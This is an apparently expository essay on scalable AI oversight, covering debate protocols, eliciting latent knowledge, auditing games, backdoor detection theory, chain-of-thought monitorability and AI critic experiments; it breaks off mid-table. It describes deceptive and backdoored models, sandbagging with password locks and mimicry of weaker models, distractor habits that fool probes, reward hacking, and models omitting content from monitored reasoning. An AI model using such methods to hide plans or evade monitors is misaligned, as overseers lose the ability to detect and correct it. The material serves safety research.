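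Much of what a model knows may not fit into a step-by-step argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge from finding patterns in data. Debate is designed for the former. An experienced engineer may be justifiably 90% sure that a design will fail without being able to write an argument that makes a layperson 90% sure. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions are like this.

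They conclude that a judge should trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. This holds for arguments with few steps and for robust arguments, which can be wrong only if many of their steps are wrong. Later researchers have worked on both kinds.

### Working through the whole argument

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras works for debaters with limited computing power because it covers only problems that the honest side can work through in full. Suppose the author splits a claim into 99 subclaims, splits each of those into 99, and splits each of the results into 99 again, giving 99³ = 970,299 final claims. The critic works through them all and points to one that the author got wrong, and a person judges only that one.

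The author cannot hide a flaw from a critic that has checked everything. But Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the debaters' work grows with the number of final claims, even though one human judgement is enough, so the method is infeasible in most cases. Ten levels of splitting instead of three would produce about 9 × 10¹⁹ final claims.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

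In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. The author, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The critic, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to continue with, and her reward depends on whether she can tell if Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of the two claims a 50% chance. Alice can't factor the number either, so she can only guess at random which estimate is too high and which is too low, and her expected reward is about zero. The proof shows that Bob can always find such estimates against a dishonest Alice, using about as much computing as she does. This is encouraging for an equally capable critic, because an author that can't find the flaw in its own argument can't exploit the errors in the critic's estimates.

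An honest Alice needs protection from a similar trick. Suppose her true claim depends on 100 steps, all correct, and Bob gives each a 99% chance of being correct. He is only one percentage point off on each step, but if he treats the steps as independent, he can give the whole claim a 37% chance of being true. Alice can't show that he is badly wrong about any single step.

An honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the main claim. An argument is stable if, for example, 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies 95% confidence in the main claim. Independent evidence can have this effect. If three independent tests are each right 90% of the time, the majority verdict is right 97% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a stable argument exists whenever there are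 enough independent pieces of evidence. But if all three tests use the same faulty data, their agreement adds nothing, and a judge may find it hard to tell whether the tests are independent.

The protocol has two other limits, according to Li and colleagues. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so an author might still get away with a lie on a particular one. It also guarantees only that Bob has some winning strategy against each dishonest strategy Alice could use. Bob's strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and he has to find it during training.

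### Checking a random step

Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol in October 2026. In their main example, an AI agent called Alice has written a social science paper that relies on a particular claim. Everyone agrees that the claim is true if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Bob has to check whether that condition holds.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support the claim. If the claim actually lacks a majority, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of picking a false one. With any number of papers, the chance is at least

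(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice is wrong about, so it doesn't matter whether she knows herself.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. One false paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, and checking one of them at random would find it only 2% of the time. The rules let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses without anyone checking a paper. To avoid this, she has to present arguments that would still hold despite a few mistakes.

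Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Suppose Alice has given an answer to each of her subclaims. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, such that any set of errors large enough to change the overall answer has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over B is at least 1 for every set B of errors that would change the answer.

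Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's overall answer is false, her false subclaims form one of the sets B, so he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get zero, so ρ is about 3.9. If Alice claims exactly two thirds of the papers, ρ approaches 4 as the number of papers grows. With 50 papers out of 99, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

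A person may not be able to judge directly whether even one paper is correct, so the procedure repeats:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each of them. Her answers have to be consistent with what she said about the current claim.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and it becomes the current claim.
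4. After an agreed number of levels, d, a person judges the claim they have reached. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

If Alice's original answer is false, there is at least a 1/ρ chance at each level that Bob's choice leads to another false answer. A single run therefore catches her with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. The chance that at least one of n runs catches her is

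1 − (63/64)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% after 191 runs. Each run needs at most one human judgement, so people judge 191 claims instead of the 970,299 they would have to judge if each claim split into 99 and they checked everything. The cost still rises quickly with depth. Ten levels would take about 3.1 million runs, which is far fewer than 9 × 10¹⁹ but far too many for people to judge.

This protocol removes both limits that Li and colleagues identify in prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and following the rules honestly is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. Bob's job is also easier because he only has to understand how the main claim depends on the subclaims, whereas in the original theory of debate he had to work out which of Alice's subclaims was false.

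### What the guarantee requires

An honest Alice can win only if her claim has a suitable decomposition, with a low ρ at every step. She must also be able to find that decomposition and answer every subclaim correctly. Irving stresses that this second condition is essential in prover-estimator debate too. Without this condition, mathematicians could make almost any problem look stable by rewriting it in terms of claims that nobody can answer.

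Many security claims lack such a decomposition. Take the claim that a program of 10,000 functions contains no back door. Alice could split it into 10,000 claims, each that one function is safe, but a single false claim would change the answer, so ρ would be 10,000 and Bob would object. She could instead split the program into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on, which would keep ρ at 4. But she would need seven levels, and 4⁷ is 16,384, more than the number of functions. The protocol would then be no better than checking every function.

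Alice would do better with many independent kinds of evidence that the program is safe. But a back door she designed to pass one test might also pass the others, so the tests may not be independent in the way she needs.

The theorems also treat human judgement as a black box, so the debaters can learn what a person would say about a claim only by asking, and whatever the person answers counts as correct. Suppose instead that people make random mistakes on 1% of claims. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of her 191 runs 85% of the time, so a single loss would be weak evidence that she was dishonest. The judge could compare loss rates instead, but an honest Alice would lose 1% of runs and a dishonest one might lose only about 2.5%, so telling them apart would take many more than 191 runs.

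Systematic mistakes are worse. In a discussion of prover-estimator debate, a commenter imagined a judge who always finds positively worded claims more believable, and an Alice who words her subclaims positively to take advantage of this. Irving replied that such a bias can make the answer wrong even if people judge every final claim without any debate. He added that some protocols might tolerate some kinds of systematic error.

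Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If ρ is at least a certain value at every step, then a procedure that reaches the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε must ask at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

questions about human judgements. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 5%, this is 58 questions, compared with the protocol's 191. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and he and the judge can see the entire argument. Both numbers grow in proportion to ρᵈ, so a cleverer way of choosing which claims to check could reduce the cost by a constant factor at most.

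Equally capable critics may still do better than this. A real critic has learned a lot about what people would say and may recognise a suspicious step without asking anyone. Li and colleagues suggest looking for protocols that use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They also note that in the theory of proofs, a checker can do much more if it can examine the code behind the answers, but they find it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

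### Whether this solves the problem

One critic of prover-estimator debate admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. The original problem was to tell long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A protocol that requires stable arguments rules out both, and the critic pointed out that nobody had doubted a judge could stay safe by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated. The critic also didn't think the protocol solves the original physics examples. The objection also applies to the newer protocol, which Li and colleagues show handles exactly the same class of problems.

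Defenders can reply that knowing exactly which arguments a judge can trust is progress. Before these results, an author could answer any robust argument with an obfuscated one, and nobody knew a general way for the honest side to win with similar effort. If most questions that matter have stable arguments, the remaining problem is small.

Nobody knows whether obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find, will be common in AI debates. One proposed test asks debaters whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a different but correct proof, so the honest debater has to rely on evidence about what makes a proof natural. Researchers can then measure how often the honest debater finds an argument that holds up. Irving considers most later experiments on AI oversight too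 weak to have detected obfuscated arguments, so it is not very reassuring that they haven't reported many.

The critic hopes for a protocol that detects when the debaters can quickly find the flawed part of a long argument. In the RSA-2048 example, both debaters can quickly tell whether a lemma in the honest proof is correct, but neither can tell which range contains the factor. If the judge could verify this difference, it could trust the honest proof even though one bad lemma would invalidate it.

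### True claims and hidden aims

Obfuscation is a problem even when the author has no private knowledge, and most deceptive authors do have some. Irving thinks that Alice, the author, shouldn't be able to hide anything from Bob, the critic, if they are similar models and Bob can see her thoughts or her context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. He thinks any guarantee against such deception needs some way to ensure that Bob knows what Alice knows.

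A critic with access to the author's thoughts would probably find a back door the author had planned. It still couldn't locate the bad step in an obfuscated argument, because those thoughts don't contain that information. But it might find a note in which the author admits the conclusion is false, and show that to the judge.

Under the theorem of Li and colleagues, Alice is guaranteed to be caught only if her answer to the original question is false. Their social science agent could deceive people without giving a false answer. It might compare 200 subgroups in data with no real effects, find about ten differences that pass the usual 5% test by chance, and report the most striking one. If the question is whether that difference is in the data, the correct answer is yes, so an honest critic will lose.

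Barnes and Christiano's rules deal with part of this problem. In each round, the debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support, so the critic can challenge a misleading conclusion drawn from true claims. The judge could ask whether the difference is evidence of a real effect. The answer would then be false, but showing that might require knowing how many comparisons the agent ran, and the finished paper may contain no trace of them.

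For code, the developers might ask whether a new login page is faster than the old one. An author that has added a back door can truthfully answer yes and defend that answer honestly at every level of the debate. To bring the back door into the debate, the developers have to ask whether the page does anything they would object to. An honest author may have no stable argument that the page does nothing objectionable, because one bad line would make that answer wrong.

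Even the right question about the code can't reveal a plan that the author hasn't yet acted on, because everything the author says about the program can be true. The developers could ask about the author's intentions instead, but the debate would still have to end in claims that a person can judge, and a safe program contains no evidence of what its author intends to do next.

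## Eliciting latent knowledge and inspecting a model from the inside

Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its predictions or actions but doesn't report. The author's network may contain evidence of what the author intends to do next even if the program it wrote does not. A critic that could read this knowledge would no longer have to guess where the author hid a flaw, and most of the advantage in premise A1 would disappear.

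### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with a more detailed version of the vault from their camera example. The SmartVault is a building that uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. It has too many controls for a person to operate, so an AI chooses the actions. The AI relies on a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

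Some action sequences produce a good video even though the diamond is missing. The AI might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a robber has left with the real one. The search selects for videos that look good, and tampering is one way to get them, so this can happen without anything like an intention to deceive. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

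The predictor must have the missing information in some form, because it has to account for the tampering to predict that the camera will show a diamond after a successful robbery. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

Developers can try to get such answers by adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions. They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell.

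To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of facts, or nodes, with links showing how the probability of each depends on others. The predictor might have a node for what is at each point in space, while a person might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

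One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's nodes into the person's. It finds the points that contain the diamond and reports the corresponding values of the person's nodes. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it still there? | Human simulator: is it still there? |
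|---|---|---|
| It stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A robber takes it, and tampering that no person would notice hides the theft | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, so both reporters get a perfect score and developers can't tell which one they have trained. If people label some cases wrongly, the human simulator copies their mistakes and scores higher than the direct translator. Training a critic on human-labelled software bugs raises the same problem, since the critic could learn either to find bugs or to predict what a human reviewer would call a bug.

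Developers can try to add harder cases. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label the video truthfully. The operator knows which of the hundred camera vulnerabilities they used, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities would get them right. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

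### Knowledge that is cheaper to learn than to explain

Another way to add harder cases is to give people AI assistants, which could teach them the facts about transistors. Christiano and colleagues consider assistants trained with debate or similar methods. They assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, so the assistants are honest and explain their discoveries as well as they can within their budget. People can then label many cases that they couldn't label before.

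Even so, Christiano and colleagues think the assistants could fall short. The predictor got its knowledge through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. People and their assistants have to get the same knowledge through experiments, hypotheses and arguments that people can follow. For some kinds of knowledge, this might take far more computing than gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does could take much more computing to train.

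This matters because "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims for a competitive solution, one that needs only slightly more computing than training the AI without the safeguard. With so little extra computing, the assistants might not be able to explain everything the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people could then pass every test and still miss tampering that exploits the part nobody has explained.

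A critic that is a copy of the author doesn't escape this problem. It has everything the author learned in training, so it may recognise that a plan is bad, but it may not have a reason the judge can check. The argument therefore threatens premise C3, that a weaker judge can confirm a flaw once the critic points to it. Suppose a network has learned from millions of experiments which proteins are toxic, and the critic says the author's new drug is one of them. The judge could look at how often the critic was right about earlier drugs. But that record covers only cases people could check, and a critic that simulates human judgment could have the same record.

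One reply is that this objection is about cost and doesn't show that debate can't reveal the tampering. The owner of the vault could pay for assistants powerful enough to keep up with the predictor. Or developers could use debate to choose the vault's actions, so that the AI carries out a plan only after its defenders convince a human judge. The owner also has little reason to care whether someone else protects a diamond more cheaply.

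The reply is right about what the counterexample shows, but the price of a safe vault is still unknown. An owner might pay ten times as much for one but couldn't pay a million times as much, and nobody has shown which is closer to the real price. Outside the vault example, developers compete with one another. Christiano and colleagues worry that plans nobody understands will work very well, and that someone will then use them despite the risks. A developer who allows only plans that a judge can follow would give up that advantage.

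The amount of computing required also matters more for an equally capable critic than for critics in general. If "equally capable" means having the same computing budget, the critic can't keep using more computing until it can explain everything. If it means having the same weights, developers can give the critic as much extra computing as they can afford, which makes the reply stronger.

The counterexample is only a possibility, however. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a coherent situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one, because they fear that methods that work for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop new ones. The counterexample is less of a concern for a company reviewing code today, since back doors in ordinary software usually rely on things engineers understand, and a critic that finds one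 can explain it in a few sentences. It is more worrying in fields such as biology, where a model may learn patterns from data that nobody can yet put into words.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a more speculative way to use fewer resources, called imitative generalization. It searches for the change to people's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions, in the hope of finding knowledge as efficiently as gradient descent does. But the best net might describe only particles and have no node for a diamond. A person using it could then predict the video perfectly without knowing how to say whether the diamond was gone.

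Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving people the code for a simulation of our universe. People might have needed thousands of years to write the code themselves, but once they could watch it run, they might soon work out which parts correspond to familiar objects. They want a procedure that would recognise the right correspondence in any model, but they don't have one.

### Auditing games

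The human simulator has access to the predictor's whole internal state and ignores nearly all of it, so access alone doesn't guarantee an honest report. Researchers study how much access helps with real models by running auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden trait and another team tries to discover it. The auditors look for dispositions more than for flaws in finished work, and they can run the model on any input they like.

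In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by illegitimate means and to conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that AISI and its partners ran later. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities, for example by answering test questions wrongly on purpose. The attacking team made five models and trained two of them to sandbag by doing badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make honest ones look suspicious.

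| Phase | What the auditors could do | Time | Models they judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read transcripts, try prompts and measure activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Train the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors wrongly accused all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. They judged only one of the five models correctly, while flipping a coin for each would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. The best sandbaggers imitated the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Measuring activations worked better than reading transcripts. The auditors used probes, simple classifiers that check the activations for signs of deception, and these picked out one sandbagger on many tests. But the distracting habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors couldn't tell which readings to trust.

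Training was the most effective tool. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagger performed at its full ability on that test. Some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, because training removes any sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to fix than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. In an earlier trial game, where the attackers made little effort, reading transcripts and trying prompts had mostly worked.

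One game with five models can't give reliable detection rates. Sheshadri and colleagues got more data by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent, which can play repeatedly without remembering the answer. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

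| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote many passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model that set up many conversations in which the target wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model that chose many opening words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Changes to the target's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

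The three best tools needed no access to the network's internals. The tools that used such access helped mainly with the easiest type of target, where five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the internal tools made the auditor slightly worse on average. Trying to make models more honest backfired because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on them.

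Internal access made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, it succeeded in 8 runs. With an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But two of the tools that needed no internal access raised the number of successful runs to 15.

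The auditor often had the evidence and failed to use it. For example, one model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, while coming up with the right hypothesis is hard. This supports C3, but it also shows how much work the critic must do before a judge has anything to confirm.

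Some features of the test probably made these success rates higher than an equally capable critic would achieve in practice. Haiku 4.5 is more recent than its target, had ten guesses, and knew that there was something to find, which a reviewer of ordinary work does not know. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a narrow behaviour trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that emerges by itself. On the other hand, a stronger auditor might make much better use of the internal tools.

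### A back door with a hidden trigger

An auditor can try thousands of inputs and still miss a behaviour that appears on only one in a trillion. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game between an attacker, who hides a back door in a function, and a defender, who tries to detect it. The function outputs 0 or 1 for each input. It might be a rule that approves or rejects loans, or a network that decides whether to cooperate.

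1. The attacker chooses an original function f from a class of functions F that both sides know, and a distribution D from which inputs come.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f\* and the trigger. The defender sees the function's complete description and has to say which pair it is.

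The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. Suppose F contains every function that answers 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, it could choose an f that answers 1 on the trigger and an f\* that answers 1 somewhere else. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would see a function that answers 1 on one input, along with some other input. The attacker would have removed a back door instead of adding one, and the defender could not tell the two cases apart.

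The defender's success depends on how flexible the class F is. Suppose F contains only rules that approve every loan applicant whose income is above some cut-off. To change the decision for one random applicant (the trigger), the attacker has to move the cut-off past that person's income, which also changes the decision for everyone in between. If ε is 0.1%, this is possible only when the trigger falls among the 0.1% of applicants just below the cut-off or the 0.1% just above it, so the attacker fails at least 99.8% of the time. If F instead contains every possible function, the attacker can change one answer without affecting the others, so checking the others won't detect the change.

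The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, d. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible pattern of answers. The cut-off rules have d = 1, because no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most

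max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means an amount proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The same quantity determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class.

To win, the defender collects the function's outputs on a random sample of inputs, learns a rule from them, and uses the rule to predict the output on the input it received. It repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output, that output doesn't fit the rest of the function's behaviour, and the defender reports a back door. With d = 100 and ε at one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs and still have at most a 20% chance of including one whose output the attacker altered. With enough repetitions, the defender then wins at least 99.8% of games.

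That strategy can take exponential time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the functions in the class from examples, however, the defender can use it and also run in polynomial time, though this may still take far more compute than the author used. To win 99% of the time, the method in the proof needs 922 votes, each requiring its own round of learning. A critic with the same compute as the author couldn't follow that method if learning the function once had used all of the author's compute, although a better method may exist.

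Detection can also be much easier than learning. In a decision tree, an input passes through yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answers, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. When the inputs are random bit strings, each question splits the inputs that reach it in half, so a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of going that deep. But a back door that affects at most one input in a trillion needs a long series of questions to single those inputs out. The defender only has to run the tree once on an input and raise the alarm if the input passes through 20 or more questions. This catches the back door more than 99.9% of the time and needs no examples.

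Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it looks at how the function reaches its answer. They have few other examples. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a back door that avoids one natural check, which is to look for combinations of values inside the formula that would be rare on ordinary inputs. Each part of Read's formula receives every possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger doesn't produce a rare one.

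### When the critic can't produce the trigger

Under widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class of possible models contains all reasonably small circuits. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under such assumptions, an attacker can plant a back door in a model so that no fast critic can find the trigger by querying the model.

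A simple program shows why finding a trigger is much harder than recognising one. Suppose the program behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, which nobody is publicly known to have found. A critic who reads the code will see the check, but a critic who can only run the program can't trigger the bad behaviour, and neither can the author or a copy of the author. The program doesn't need to contain the factors, because it can check them by multiplying them, so the bad behaviour could go untriggered for years until someone publishes them. In a neural network, the same check might be spread across millions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

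An auditor who tests a model before deployment has to produce the trigger, while a monitor that watches the model in use can wait for it to appear. This is why Christiano and colleagues let their defender see the trigger. A developer can rely on the monitor if it can block the action in time. But the monitor still has to recognise that something is wrong, and the cryptographic results show that for some functions, even a defender with the trigger and the complete function can't recognise this quickly.

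Christiano and colleagues intend the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The function f stands for a fully cooperative model and f\* for a deceptively aligned one, which behaves the same on almost all training inputs. The trigger stands for an input from which the model can tell that it is no longer in training. They point out that the analogy breaks down because the game's trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptively aligned model can respond to whatever cue its training happened to make useful. The theorems that favour the defender may therefore not apply to such a model.

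They also distrust learning as a defence in this case, because it relies on the same kind of process that produced the deceptive model. A defence would be more convincing if it identified how a model works out whether it is in training. Developers also have a record of the training process and the data, which the game doesn't give the defender. In the cryptographic example, a defender who knew how the attacker had built the function could find the trigger easily.

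### Reasoning text as evidence

A model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, is the easiest internal evidence to read. A critic with access to that text may find the model's plan stated outright. AISI studies chain of thought as part of what its *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability, or how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

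In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how such evidence was likely to become less useful without intervention. AISI then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

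Reasoning text is good evidence if a model has to write its reasoning down to do anything difficult and has little control over what it writes. Both conditions are becoming less true. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

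*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a wider range of tasks. It estimates that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Their new estimate is rough because few of the tasks were hard enough to show the model's limit.

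Models' control over their reasoning text has changed quickly too. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over it. By December, according to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when researchers told them to. They still had difficulty sustaining this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models explicitly instructed to leave something out, so the result doesn't show how often a model would do this without being told to.

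Developers may find the trend hard to avoid, because it partly follows from ordinary ways of improving models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text and after some changes to their design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI describes its measures of both abilities as imperfect, but expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

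How much a critic loses depends on how long the author's deception takes to plan. An agent that falsifies a result during twelve hours of research has to keep its notes, figures and conclusions consistent, and may find that hard without writing something revealing. A back door in a single function might take an engineer only a few minutes to devise, so a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything might be able to plan one without leaving any notes. A copy of the author could recompute the activations that contain the plan, but the problem of the two reporters would arise again when the critic tried to read them.

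Reasoning text can still expose a deceptive author that writes down its plan, but the absence of a plan in that text has become weaker evidence that the author is honest. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a piece of code contains a planted back door. If a deceptive author would mention its plan in its reasoning 90% of the time, finding no mention reduces the chance to about 1%. If it would mention the plan only half the time, finding no mention reduces the chance to about 5%.

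## Experiments with AI critics on flawed and deceptive work

Researchers can test a critic by giving it some work they know to be flawed and some they believe to be sound. The detection rate is the share of flawed work that the critic flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that it flags. Researchers need both rates to judge a critic, because one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

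How far a result applies to a deceptive author also depends on where the flaws came from. Most experiments use honest mistakes, because models make plenty of them. Others use flaws that someone was told to plant. Flaws that a model chose because it expected a critic to miss them are much rarer, and researchers often can't be sure they have any.

### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

In an early experiment at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary says that a story is set in a medieval kingdom, and a good criticism is that the kingdom is in a video game. Each model learned both tasks together, so the critic had the same weights as the summariser and should have had any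 information the summariser had about its own mistakes.

On ordinary summaries with accidental flaws, people who saw the critic's comments found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with an intended flaw, and readers with the critic's help found that flaw 50% more often. Because people planted these flaws on instruction, the experiment doesn't show how the critic would do against a deceptive copy of itself. The 50% figure is also a relative gain for human readers, not a detection rate for the critic. It would be the same if readers went from finding 20% of the flaws to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

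The critic had to produce a criticism even when a summary was perfect, so its false-alarm rate was not useful. The models could separately score whether a summary had flaws and whether a criticism was valid. A developer could use those scores to discard bad criticisms.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics, and on the whole they were better at criticising their own work. In this experiment at least, the author gained no advantage over the critic when both became more capable.

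Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model writes answers (generation), tells good answers from flawed ones with a yes or no (discrimination), and explains flaws to a person (critique). A model that is better at discrimination than critique can recognise flaws that it doesn't put into words. The researchers found no clear sign that critique was catching up with discrimination as models grew. This limits premise C3, that a weaker judge can confirm a flaw once the critic points to it, because the judge can't check a suspicion that the critic can't explain.

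*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from OpenAI, tested critics on code into which people had inserted bugs. The researchers also trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with the code. Small discriminators did badly, which suggests that the inserted bugs left no obvious trace. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A critic can therefore explain a flaw that a discriminator has failed to recognise, perhaps because the critic works through the code as it writes. However, an early critic did not significantly help people on difficult competition problems.

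### A copy of the author helps some judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on harder problems. One model tries to solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. A copy of that model, acting as the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. All three models see the whole problem, and the researchers have an answer key. The flaws are honest mistakes, since the first model is trying to solve the problem and isn't made to defend an answer other than its own.

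The researchers compared this with the same procedure without a critic. They scored judges by a measure called macro-F1, which penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. For correct answers,

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, b is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and c is the number of correct answers it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this and the matching figure for wrong answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

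| Author and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (author, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | How often the judge checked for itself (without critic, with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
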